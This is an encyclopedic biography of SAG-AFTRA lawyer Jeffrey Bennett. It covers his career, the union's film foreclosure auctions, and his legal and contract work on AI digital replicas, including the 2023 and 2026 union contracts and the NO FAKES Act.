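# Jeffrey Bennett, general counsel and later chief legal officer of SAG-AFTRA

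## Education and career in announcements and official biographies

Jeffrey Bennett is an American labor and entertainment lawyer and the chief legal officer of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 actors, recording artists, broadcasters and other performers. He joined its predecessor, the Screen Actors Guild (SAG), around 2000 and became general counsel, the head of the union's legal department, in 2021. By mid-March 2026 the union had promoted him to chief legal officer, a new post. Since about 2023 his public work has mostly concerned generative AI and digital replicas. Generative AI is software that learns from existing material to produce new text, images, sound or video. Digital replicas are realistic computer-made copies of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. His work had also involved replicas earlier, through a campaign for a New York law that passed in 2020.

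SAG was founded in 1933 and merged in 2012 with AFTRA, the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, to form SAG-AFTRA. The new union joined the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, that August, according to its members' magazine (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). SAG-AFTRA negotiates pay and working conditions with employers and enforces the resulting contracts, and much of the enforcement falls to its legal department. When a producer breaks a contract, the union can file a grievance. If that fails, it can go to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome binds both sides. BHBA's *Matt Blackett*, a biography on the Beverly Hills Bar Association's site, describes the work of a manager who served under Bennett, then general counsel: running grievances and arbitrations, litigating, supplying lawyers to contract negotiations, and working with the union's leaders on AI strategy.

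Nearly everything on record about Bennett's education and career comes from his employer, either directly or through news outlets that carried its announcements. These sources are good evidence for a title or starting date, but weaker evidence for how much one lawyer contributed to a joint result.

### Education and work before the union

Bennett earned a bachelor's degree in history at Wittenberg University in Springfield, Ohio, and a law degree at Whittier Law School in California. The union has given no graduation year for either. When announcing a promotion, the Screen Actors Guild (2007) listed two earlier jobs: one in business affairs at the William Morris Agency, a talent agency, and one as a partner in the law firm Bennett, Callie and Helmer, where he represented creative artists. SAG-AFTRA's later official biography of him as general counsel added a third job, policy analyst for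 the governor of Alaska, without naming the governor. Neither account dates these jobs, so their order is uncertain.

In 2007 Bennett was also teaching entertainment law as an adjunct professor at Western State University College of Law. The union's December 2015 announcement of his next promotion referred to that post in the past tense. The announcement, preserved in BroadwayWorld's *SAG-AFTRA Announces New N.Y. Local Executive Director*, also lists him as licensed to practice in New York, California and the District of Columbia.

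It also credits him with the Judge Barry Russell Award for Outstanding Achievement in Federal Courts and Practice, from the Federal Bar Association. The union gives no year or explanation for the award. Pepperdine Law's *Tracy Smith Named Recipient* (2018) describes a prize with nearly the same name. The association's Los Angeles chapter gives that prize each year to one student from each of five area law schools for excellence in federal practice courses. If the two are the same, Bennett most likely won it as a student at Whittier, and it would have no bearing on his later work for performers.

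### Posts at SAG and SAG-AFTRA

Sources give different dates for when Bennett started at the union. According to the Screen Actors Guild in 2007, he joined in 2000 as a business representative in the Residuals Claims Department, which pursued unpaid residuals, the payments performers receive when a work is reused. He moved to the legal department in 2002. The 2015 announcement on BroadwayWorld gives 2001 as his starting year. TheWrap's report of his latest promotion, *SAG-AFTRA Promotes Arianna Ozzanto to Dual CFO-COO Role*, describes his work with the organization as having "spanned more than 17 years." That is true on either date but far too low, since he had been there for about 25 years by 2026. The 2007 account deserves the most weight because SAG wrote it closest to the events and tied the year to a particular job and department.

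Bennett was first a case manager and then counsel, but no dates are available for either post. On May 1, 2007, he became deputy general counsel in New York, where he managed SAG's legal staff and oversaw its legal affairs across the eastern United States. He reported to the general counsel, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. Sometime before December 2015, he became chief deputy general counsel. His duties in that post included advising executives and elected leaders and advocating for the union on public policy.

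On January 1, 2016, Bennett became executive director of the New York Local, the union's branch in the city, while keeping his existing role. He ran the New York office and acted as the link between the branch's elected leaders, members and professional staff. Public policy was therefore already part of both jobs when the fight over New York's replica law began.

The general counsel's post opened in 2021, when SAG-AFTRA announced that Crabtree-Ireland, general counsel since 2006, would become national executive director and chief negotiator on June 21. TheWrap dates Bennett's appointment as general counsel to 2021 but gives no day or month. That October, according to Amsterdam News, the union named Rebecca Damon, until then an elected officer, to Bennett's old post of executive director in New York. As general counsel, Bennett oversaw the legal department and four others, which handled government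 affairs and public policy, professional representatives, foreign royalties and residuals analysis, and international affairs.

SAG-AFTRA announced Bennett's promotion to chief legal officer in early 2026, along with three other staff moves. He still signed as general counsel in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* (Bennett, 2026), a February 27 article on a proposed federal law about replicas. The chief legal officer oversees all of the union's legal and public policy matters. Sarah Fowler, senior deputy general counsel since 2021, replaced him as general counsel. Bennett also took joint charge of the union's Center for Business Innovation with Damon and another executive, Jorge Aguirre.

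Bennett has worked since at least 2007 under Crabtree-Ireland, who still leads the staff. In *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Promoted to SAG-AFTRA CEO With 4-Year Contract Extension*, Fuster (2026) reported in October that 98% of the union's board had voted to make Crabtree-Ireland chief executive, with a contract through 2032.

### The film foreclosure project

In every account of Bennett's career except the brief 2026 news report, the union singles out one piece of his early legal work, a project to collect money from film producers by seizing their films.

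The money at stake was mostly residuals. In *An Actor's Cautionary Tale* (2014), the entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel put these at up to 40 percent of an actor's income, and at about $2 billion a year for actors, writers, directors and musicians together. They are hard to collect from small producers. SAG-AFTRA's *Residuals Reserves and Collection Agreements* explains that the union asks producers for guarantees because independent filmmakers usually set up a company for a single film, and such a company often owns nothing and soon closes, while the duty to pay residuals lasts far longer. The company's only valuable asset may be the film, and the union can win its case against the company and still collect nothing.

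The union takes a security interest in the film, which is a creditor's claim on particular property, like a mortgage on a house. The current terms appear in SAG-AFTRA's *Security Agreement*, a sample form for independent theatrical films, though the forms behind the first foreclosures may have differed. The producer pledges all rights in the film, including the copyright, screenplay, music and merchandising rights, and whatever the film earns. This secures everything the producer owes under the union contract: wages, overtime, residuals, late charges, and pension and health contributions. The union's claim ranks ahead of other creditors' claims, except those of certain lenders and others whom the agreement allows to go first. The union also has the film's ownership history recorded at the US Copyright Office to protect its claim if the producer goes bankrupt.

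If the producer then misses a payment, the union sends written notice, and the producer has 30 days to pay. The union can also take the debt to arbitration and ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it an enforceable judgment. Justia's *Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists v. Standing Room* is an example of court confirmation, though not of foreclosure. A federal judge confirmed an award from August 2010 and ordered Standing Room Pictures to pay $49,554.77 on behalf of the performers.

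If the producer still does not pay, the union can foreclose. It takes control of the film rights and sells them, at a public auction or privately, after at least ten business days' notice. The union may bid for the film itself, and it may require the buyer to take on future residuals so that the performers keep earning from the film. The proceeds go first to the costs of the sale, including lawyers' fees, and then to the debt. The producer receives anything left over, or remains liable for any shortfall as far as the law allows.

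SAG held its first public foreclosure auction at its Los Angeles headquarters on July 13, 2004. The guild offered seven independent films, including *The Linguini Incident*, *Traveller* and *Telling Lies in America*, whose producers owed more than $400,000 in residuals (Screen Actors Guild, *Guild takes stand against problem producers*, 2004). Kay (2004), in the trade paper Screen International, called the auction an "unprecedented step."

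SAG announced that it had sold the rights to seven films, but by its own account only one had found a buyer, for a five-figure sum, and a sales agent was to offer the other six privately. Even the highest five-figure sum would have covered less than a quarter of the debt. SAG promised a total for early 2005, but no such figure has been found. Deterrence may have mattered as much as the money. Crabtree-Ireland, then a deputy assistant general counsel, warned producers that "this was not a one-time event."

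The Screen Actors Guild's *Notice of Disposition of Collateral* for November 9, 2004 advertised another auction within four months, and the guild scheduled one more for December 2005. Its notice for December 2007 listed 14 films, including *The Addiction* and *Dinner Rush*. SAG-AFTRA continued the practice after the merger, giving notice of a sale of 13 films in March 2017 through a company that had taken over its claims as creditor.

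Bennett's place on the Judgment Realization Project, the team that oversaw the foreclosures, is well documented, but there is no public account of which tasks he performed or whether the idea was his. In 2007 the Screen Actors Guild wrote that he had "played a pivotal role" in the project, and the union has repeated the phrase ever since. He was in the legal department at the time of the first auction, but in 2004 SAG credited the auction to its legal and financial assurances departments together, and the only lawyer it quoted was Crabtree-Ireland.

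### Copyright and the right of publicity before 2023

Bennett gave his views in a short interview with the Copyright Alliance, *Five Questions with SAG-AFTRA's Jeffrey Bennett*. The Copyright Alliance is an advocacy group for copyright holders, and SAG-AFTRA is a member. The interview is undated, but it lists Bennett as New York executive director, which places it between 2016 and 2021.

A performers' union is unusual in such a group because studios and record companies own most of the copyrights. Bennett addressed this by explaining that, under many union contracts, members are paid each time a work goes to a new market or territory. When the owner earns more from the copyright, performers have more to share. In the foreclosure project, the performers' pay likewise had to come out of the value of the film.

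Asked what he would change in copyright law, Bennett named the "broken notice and takedown system" of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the lack of pay for recording artists when traditional radio stations play their music. Under the act, a 1998 US law, an online platform avoids liability for its users' infringements if it removes material after the copyright owner complains. US law requires traditional radio stations to pay for the use of the song, which benefits songwriters, but not for the use of the recording. Neither point is about AI, and replicas do not come up in the interview.

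They were already a concern for his union in New York. The relevant law was the right of publicity, a mostly state-level right to control the commercial use of one's name, image, likeness or voice. New York protected living people against unauthorized use in advertising and trade, but that protection ended at death, and performers had campaigned since the 1980s to extend it. New technology gave them a second reason to campaign. In its magazine, SAG-AFTRA (2018) described how filmmakers, with the estates' consent, had created new performances by the dead actors Peter Cushing and Paul Walker by combining another performer's movements with old footage and pictures. The union asked what would happen if a producer scanned an actor for a pilot episode and then used the scan in every later episode without hiring the actor again.

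Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who specializes in the right of publicity, sharply criticized the bill. The previous summer, in *Letters Submitted in Opposition to Proposed New York Right of Publicity Bill*, Rothman (2017) had objected to wording that SAG-AFTRA wanted to add. The bill exempted books, films and other expressive works, and the union proposed to withdraw the exemption where a use would "replace professional performance or modeling services." Rothman thought this would largely defeat the exemptions. A year later, in *New York Right of Publicity Bill Resurrected Again*, Rothman (2018) called the section on digital replicas so broad that it might cover an ordinary biographical film in which one actor plays another at work. She also argued that the bill could hurt the union's own members because it made a person's identity transferable, so a creditor, a former spouse or an overreaching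 manager might end up owning it.

The New York Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, passed the bill on June 18, 2018. According to the union's statement in BroadwayWorld's *SAG-AFTRA Issues Statement On The Passing Of New York Assembly Bill* (2018), the bill would have clarified entertainers' rights over their digital replicas, banned deepfake pornography, and given heirs control for 40 years after a death. Damon told members in *Pending New York Image and Voice Rights Bill* that the Senate had ended its session without acting on the bill. In June 2019, SAG-AFTRA (2019) backed a new bill that required consent for digital performances and for digitized nudity and sex scenes.

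In July 2020 a bill passed the Senate 60 to 0 and the Assembly 140 to 1, and Governor Andrew Cuomo later signed it. As SAG-AFTRA summarized it, the law bars the use of a dead person's voice and image in advertising and trade, and deceptive uses of a dead performer's digital image and voice in expressive works. It also prohibits distributing digitally made, sexually explicit material without the written approval of the performer shown. The law did not change existing protection for the living, which the union took to cover a "digital avatar and digital voice" in advertising. That seems to answer part of Rothman's criticism, because the 2018 bill would also have created a new right of publicity for the living. But apart from the rule on explicit material, the law gave living performers no new protection against replicas in films and other expressive works.

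Bennett is absent from the union's public statements for most of the campaign. The speakers in 2018 were union president Gabrielle Carteris, national executive director David White and Damon, and when the bill passed in 2020 the union credited its New York members. The exception is SAG-AFTRA's statement on the signing, *Legislation Establishes Protections Against Revenge Porn and "Deep Fakes"*, in which Damon thanked the members and staff and named two people, former SAG president Richard Masur and Bennett, along with "their respective committees and teams." By his own account in the Copyright Alliance interview, Bennett supervised the union's legal and government affairs operations, so the campaign fell within his responsibilities. Together the two sources are good evidence that he had a real part in the law, but they do not establish that he wrote any of its text, or the wording that Rothman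 attacked in 2017.

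## Union letters and statements to members on AI contracts

As general counsel, Bennett signed a letter telling employers that they had to negotiate with SAG-AFTRA before acquiring AI rights from its members. He argued that digitally replicating a performer and training generative AI on performances were both mandatory subjects of bargaining, meaning that US labor law requires employers to negotiate them with the union before setting terms. He wrote that any clause in an individual performer's contract granting these rights was void until the union had negotiated those terms.

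The letter's exact date and full list of recipients are unclear. Judging by Bennett's title, it was written between 2021 and early 2026. SAG-AFTRA's timeline of its AI work lists a March 2023 press release with the same argument about bargaining, but the union kept repeating that argument afterwards, so the release does not settle the letter's date.

### The labor law behind the letter

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions in private companies, requires an employer to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, which are "mandatory" subjects. Either side may decline to bargain over other lawful matters, which are "permissive" subjects. On a mandatory subject, an employer may not impose new terms before bargaining or bypass the union to make its own deals with workers. The Supreme Court held in *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944) that employers cannot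 use individual contracts to escape the duty to bargain. However, neither side has to agree, and an employer can generally impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock.

The union took the position that replicas and AI training are mandatory subjects of bargaining. The case for replicas is fairly strong, since a replica can do work for which a producer would otherwise pay the performer. The case for training is harder to make, because the performer has already done the work and the studio usually owns the recording. In a statement supporting the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition on AI and creative work, SAG-AFTRA treated the question of replicas as settled, calling direct deals with performers "a clear violation" of the National Labor Relations Act.

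The union was more cautious with its own members in late 2023. In SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, it told them that AI involved both mandatory and permissive subjects of bargaining and that the line between them "isn't entirely clear." Some performers had found fine print in their contracts that let producers use their "simulated likeness and voice." The union said it had long considered such language void but had no arbitration decisions supporting this. By March 2024, *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) had narrowed the claim to language that conflicted with a performer's rights under the union contract. This was easier to defend because a contract with specific rules on replicas existed by then.

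### Digital replicas in the 2023 contracts

That contract came out of a strike that SAG-AFTRA's members began in July 2023, partly over AI. They struck against the companies represented by the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the film studios and streaming services. The union tentatively approved a deal on November 8, 118 days into the strike, according to Khoriaty's *Artificial Actors*. The resulting TV/Theatrical Contracts are the union's main agreements with those companies.

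The full terms are in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which divides computer-made performers into three main kinds:

- An **employment-based digital replica** copies the voice or likeness of a performer hired for the film. The performer takes part in making it, usually by undergoing a scan, and the producer uses it to show the performer in material that he or she did not perform.
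- An **independently created digital replica** is a recognizable copy of a real performer, playing a character, in a film for which the producer has not hired that performer in the role. An actor might, for example, have a replica made and license it to a producer.
- A **synthetic performer** gives the clear impression of being a human actor but is not recognizable as any identifiable performer, and no human provides its voice.

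A producer who wants to scan a performer must get the performer's consent and give 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if that comes later. The producer also needs consent to use the replica for new material, and must provide a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. Producers need no consent if the material stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded," and they may make many routine changes in editing. They need new consent to use the replica in a different film, and they cannot obtain it when first hiring the performer unless the films belong to an identified series, such as a trilogy.

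Payment depends on how much work the replica replaces. Suppose a producer hired an actor for one day on a film in early 2026 at the union's minimum rate, which SAG-AFTRA's wage table for theatrical films lists as $1,246 a day until June 30, 2026. The producer scans the actor on a separate day and owes $1,246 for that session and another $1,246 for the day of performance. The producer later uses the replica in additional scenes that would have taken the actor three days, and owes 3 × $1,246, or $3,738, bringing the total to $6,230. If the scan had taken place on the performance day, it would have counted as ordinary work time, and the total would have been $4,984 before any overtime. The replica's three days also count toward the actor's residuals.

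The producer must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days the replica has saved. Some performers get no extra pay. If a television actor's fee already covers six days of work, for instance, the producer can film the actor for three days and use the replica for the equivalent of three more at no added cost. Highly paid film actors who work under a section of the contract called Schedule F also get no extra pay.

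Background actors, who appear in scenes but do not play principal roles, have similar rights to notice and consent. If they are scanned on a day when they are not otherwise working, they receive a day's pay. A producer may not use their replicas to avoid hiring the number of background actors the contract requires for a scene.

The protection against synthetic performers was much weaker. A producer who used one in a human role, in place of a performer it would have hired under the contract, had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any," but the union could not veto the use. The producer needed a performer's consent only if it had put that person's name and a facial feature into a prompt and the feature was recognizable in the result. The companies agreed only to meet regularly with the union to discuss possible payment for AI training. Performers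 and the union could take violations of these rules to arbitration, but an arbitrator could award only money and could not order a producer to remove a replica from a film.

### The dispute over ratification

The agreement needed the members' approval, and some of them thought its AI terms were too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) reported on November 15 that Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator, and Fran Drescher, then the union's president, were defending the terms against members' criticism. Bennett also defended them in a social media post shortly before voting closed on December 5. Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA General Counsel on AI Issues; Voting Ends December 5th*, which printed the post in full, described it as an answer to actor Matthew Modine, actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman, and others who had given AI and consent as reasons for not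 voting yes.

The critics objected that consent means little if an actor can lose the job for refusing. A star might be able to strike out a scanning clause, but an actor who needs the work may have to sign. Bennett replied that consent "may never be demanded" and could only come from "an informed choice of the performer."

The contract does not support that claim. It stops producers from using a replica without any required consent, but does not stop them from hiring only people who agree. SAG-AFTRA had conceded this in its FAQ. Asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not consent, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." It explained that producers had already made scanning a condition of employment, and that the new terms at least gave performers advance notice and a clear description. An actor may have to accept a replica to get one part but, under the rule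 on later films, generally does not have to agree to its use in unrelated films at the same time.

Bennett also told members that a replica "is never owned by a production entity under these new terms," and that ownership of a performer's "AI Body" remained with the performer. As written, this was wrong. The contract has no clause giving performers ownership of their replicas. According to the union's own FAQ and March 2024 bulletin, the employer legally owns all materials created from a performer's work on a film, and the consent rule restricts how it may use them. Bennett's claim would have been more defensible if he had distinguished the replica from the performer's underlying rights, since a studio can own the computer file while the performer keeps rights in the voice and face that it copies.

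Third, he warned that without the new terms, "the deceptive and nonconsensual use of AI is fair game." That is hard to reconcile with the union's position that producers already had to bargain over replicas and that clauses taking those rights were void. Rejecting the deal would not have changed labor law or state right-of-publicity laws. A good but more modest reason to vote yes was that rejection would have left performers relying on a legal theory that no arbitrator had endorsed, instead of written rules and a set procedure for enforcing them.

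Bennett gave a fuller account of the change in a live session with Crabtree-Ireland on Instagram, which the union rebroadcast as a podcast after the vote. He said that as late as January 2023, the studios had maintained that they needed no consent to create or use replicas. "They recognize now they can't do this without consent," he told members, according to SAG-AFTRA. This is the union's description of the studios' bargaining position. The signed contract confirms that the studios accepted a consent requirement, but its exceptions make "can't" too strong.

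Bennett's post gave less attention to other gaps. The actor Erik Passoja told LAist that he was particularly worried about stunt performers and people who play nonhuman characters. The contract gives some basis for that concern, because its rules on using employment-based replicas do not apply to feats too dangerous for a human or to scenes in which the performer is unrecognizable, such as when the character is masked.

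During the campaign, someone circulated a deepfake video in which Crabtree-Ireland appeared to make false statements about the contract, as he later recounted in *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger* (America's Work Force Union Podcast). Tens of thousands of people saw it before Instagram took it down after five days. Members ratified the contract on December 5 with 78.33 percent of the vote (DLA Piper, 2023).

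### Motion capture and the video game strike

Video game companies bargain separately, under the union's Interactive Media Agreement, and the union went on strike against them in July 2024. The two sides had settled nearly everything except AI. Much of the remaining dispute concerned motion capture, in which sensors or cameras record a performer's movements for animators to use in a game character. The union said the companies offered to get consent and pay for AI copies of that work only when the character looked like the performer. Most characters do not, because one performer may play a soldier, a monster and several passers-by.

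Bennett discussed the issue in October 2024 at TheGrill, an entertainment industry conference. TheWrap's *New AI Protections Laws Aren't a 'Silver Bullet' Against Rapidly Changing Tech* (2024) quotes him telling the companies to "respect human creative performance, whether that's voice or physical performance." He argued that if they needed people to animate their characters, they should not copy those performances into other characters and games without consent for each use.

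He also urged the game companies to "do the same thing that all these other industries and companies have done." But the film deal defines a replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness and does not mention movement, so the union seems to have been asking game companies for more on motion capture than the film studios had expressly granted.

During the strike, SAG-AFTRA signed interim or independent agreements covering more than 160 games and presented them to members as proof that its terms were workable. It complained that the main group of companies still refused to tell performers how they had used a replica after getting consent. The employers made a new offer on April 30, 2025, and the union answered two days later with a detailed counterproposal, set out in its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). The two sides reached a tentative agreement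 in June, the union suspended the strike on June 11, and members ratified the contract in July. The contract requires consent and disclosure when companies use replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Bennett spoke publicly for the union's position, but there is no evidence that he negotiated the settlement.

### What changed in 2026

The film and television contracts were due to expire on June 30, 2026. The union opened talks in February, about four months earlier than usual, and announced a deal on May 2 without a strike. Members ratified it on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). About 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

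Crabtree-Ireland was again chief negotiator. In the union's magazine article on the deal, president Sean Astin, who chaired the negotiating committee, praised Crabtree-Ireland and two contracts executives, Ray Rodriguez and Jessica Johnson. The article does not mention Bennett, by then chief legal officer. His department routinely supplied lawyers to negotiations, so it may well have advised on the terms, but nothing on record shows that he worked on a particular clause.

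The main AI changes from the 2023 contract, listed below, come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Definition required the performer's physical participation | Same protections as a replica made from a scan |
| Independently created replica | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals where a human performer would earn them |
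| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Allowed within the limits of earlier consent | Barred where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer | Notice and a chance to bargain | Fixed bargaining schedule, a test of added value, and potentially higher damages |

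The changes only partly address the 2023 criticism. A producer must now have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but does not automatically have to disclose it. None of the listed changes prevents a producer from turning down an actor who refuses to be scanned. The new terms also weaken Bennett's claim about ownership, because they cover what happens when a producer "transfers ownership of the digital replica." The original producer generally remains responsible for the performer's protections unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner accepts the same obligations in writing.

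The rules on synthetic performers, which the contract now calls "synthetics," changed the most. Producers stated they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a human performer and a digital replica. Crabtree-Ireland told America's Work Force Union Podcast that a producer must justify that value to the union and then bargain for about 26 days. If the producer goes ahead without an agreement, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human performer would have earned. He said a complete ban would not have bound AI companies outside the union's contracts, and that the studios feared losing ground to them. The new test is stronger than the old duty to give notice, but its effect will depend largely on how arbitrators interpret "significant."

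They may have several years to do so, because the contract runs until June 30, 2030. Its term is a year longer than usual, and RedShark News (2026) reported criticism of that length given how quickly AI is advancing.

Bennett's letter had called both replicas and AI training mandatory subjects of bargaining, but the terms on training changed less. A producer must now notify the union if it is paid for licensing performances to an unaffiliated company to train a publicly available commercial AI system. The union can then ask for a meeting about the license, including "remuneration, if any." The duty does not apply when a studio trains its own system, and it gives performers no right to refuse.

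## Articles and interviews on digital replica laws

A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so it gives an actor no claim against a stranger who clones the actor's face and posts the result online. Bennett looks to legislation for that protection, mainly to the proposed Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. The bill would give everyone a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or likeness.

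### How the bill would work

The current text is the version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* that the Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, 2026. The right belongs to every individual, famous or not. It lasts for ten years after death, and heirs can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they show recent public use of the voice or likeness. Keeping an old film on sale counts as use, so the heirs of a well-known actor should find renewal easy.

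The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. It must appear in a recording, image or video in which that person did not perform, or one that materially changes the fundamental character of what the person did. The definition would not cover cartoons or authorized remixing or remastering. Like the 2023 film contract, the bill covers voice and visual likeness but does not mention movement, which leaves out much of what motion-capture performers do.

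Under the bill, a person would be liable for making a replica available to the public without permission if they knew it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Making a replica in private would remain legal. The bill also covers products designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without authorization, but not general-purpose video generators that can copy a face.

Several uses need no permission:

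- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses

None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

Living people could license the right but not sell it. An adult's license could last at most ten years and would need the person's own signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A child's license could last at most five years, would end when the child turned 18 and would need a court's approval. These limits would not apply to licenses governed by a union contract that addresses replicas, so SAG-AFTRA and the studios could keep their own consent rules.

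### One video, from posting to removal

Suppose a convincing copy of an actor recommends a diet pill in a video that a stranger uploads to a large video site. The uploader, who knows the actor never agreed, would be liable as soon as the video goes up. The actor could sue for $5,000 or for actual losses plus the uploader's profits, whichever is greater. Labeling the video as AI-generated would not be a defense.

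Before the site can be liable, the actor or a representative must send a signed notice to the site's registered agent. The notice must identify the actor and the video's location, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exemption applies. The site must then remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible," with no fixed number of hours, and tell both sides it has done so.

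The site must also remove matching copies that users upload after it has processed the notice. It finds them by a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. This duty doesn't cover copies that were already online before the notice, which need their own notices. A site may also choose a fingerprinting method that detects only exact copies, which could miss a cropped or re-edited version.

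An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must be signed in person before a notary and include contact details, a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to be sued in federal court. The site may then restore the video after waiting at least 14 days, but it does not have to. If the actor sues, the video stays down. The actor can also get a subpoena from a court clerk ordering the site to disclose what it knows about the uploader's identity.

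A site that ignores the notice risks damages of $25,000 for the video if it has otherwise made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. Without that effort, it would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000.

### Bennett's case in 2024

Bennett set out his priorities in October 2024 at TheGrill, the conference where he also discussed the video game strike. California Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed two laws that the union supported. AB 2602 requires contracts to specify how a producer will use a performer's replica, and AB 1836 requires an estate's consent before anyone uses a replica of a dead performer. Bennett told TheWrap that no such law was a "silver bullet" and described the union's local, state and federal efforts as "a web of protections." The two laws support his point, since neither gives living actors a quick way to remove a stranger's video that uses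 their replica.

Bennett called the NO FAKES Act "an imperfect compromise to accomplish a goal that I feel is urgent." He said broadcasters, studios, record labels, First Amendment scholars, artists' groups and unions had bargained over its language. He said he would accept their compromises in return for an intellectual property right that "most importantly" let people take material off platforms.

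The kind of right matters because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The law doesn't shield them from intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether claims under a state right of publicity qualify. The NO FAKES Act would settle the question for replicas because its text defines it as an intellectual property law. Platforms would then have a legal reason to respond to a takedown notice wherever the actor lived.

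At the same event, Bennett contrasted AI companies' promises of scientific and medical breakthroughs with a Toys R Us advertisement made that June with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and asked why anyone would spend $100 billion on a machine to make it. The figure was rhetorical, since no company had spent that much on advertising tools. The same research can also serve both science and entertainment. He made a stronger point when he hoped that audiences would not want everything they watch to be synthetic, because that is a question of taste that viewers can settle for themselves.

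### The *Daily Journal* article

Bennett made his fullest argument for the bill in February 2026 in the *Daily Journal*, a California legal newspaper. He argued that state laws leave a gap, that the version introduced in 2025 fills it narrowly, and that the First Amendment permits the bill.

Bennett wrote that no uniform federal right protects people against digital replicas, while generative AI lets anyone make one "convincing enough to fool your family." In an interview around the same time, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA Discusses AI Protections With NO FAKES Act*, he said that publicity rights still work against a known company that uses someone's image, but work poorly against anonymous accounts whose videos others have already copied. He therefore preferred having platforms remove the material to pursuing every uploader.

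That is a good argument for a federal takedown rule, but it gives weaker support to his claim that the bill "replaces today's fragmented state-law patchwork" with a national standard. The current text overrides some state claims about replicas in expressive works, but it preserves any that existed on January 2, 2025. Those include claims under California's two laws, which took effect the day before, and New York's 2020 law. A film company would have to follow many of the state laws as well as the federal one.

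Bennett argued that the bill is narrow because it covers only a realistic "digital clone" and penalizes its use, not its creation. Both points are broadly right. He also wrote that "at its core" the bill regulates commercial exploitation and the replacement of performances, but the current text is not limited to those uses. Someone who posts a realistic replica of a neighbor without making money or replacing anyone's work is liable unless an exemption applies.

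On free speech, he noted that copyright and trademark law also restrict expression, and that courts accept these laws when they are viewpoint-neutral and suitably limited. He presented the exemptions as a real concession by performers, who would have to tolerate unpleasant but lawful uses of their faces, and wrote that he accepted this if it was "the price for a strong First Amendment."

### How far *Zacchini* reaches

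Bennett cited one case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court weighed the right of publicity against the First Amendment. Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio county fair. A television reporter filmed his entire act of about 15 seconds after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the news. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the First Amendment did not protect the broadcast. The majority likened Zacchini's right of publicity to copyright and reasoned that people would be less willing to pay for the act if they could see it free on television.

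Bennett described this as a ruling on "performance replacement." The court's reasoning supports his argument, because a replica that plays a part can take work from an actor, much as the broadcast could reduce Zacchini's ticket sales. But the station broadcast a performance that Zacchini had given, while a replica in a new film shows one that never happened. The majority also expressly limited its ruling to the broadcast of an entire act. The precedent applies best to a replica of a singer performing the singer's own concert, and it offers little guidance on replicas in a biographical film or a political joke.

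Zacchini also asked the courts only for payment, not to stop the broadcast. The NO FAKES Act would lead platforms to remove videos before a judge ruled on them, and *Zacchini* does not address whether Congress may do that.

Bennett could have found closer support in two 2013 decisions. Federal appeals courts allowed former college football players to pursue claims against Electronic Arts over realistic avatars of them in its video games. The courts rejected the company's First Amendment defense even though the avatars were computer-made likenesses in new works. However, the avatars did in the game what the players had done on the field, and the players were suing over a product already sold rather than demanding that a website delete it.

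### Satire and over-removal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) called it "another layer of internet censorship" that fails to target the real privacy harms of replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material and burdens creators with an "unworkable" counter-notice system (*AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

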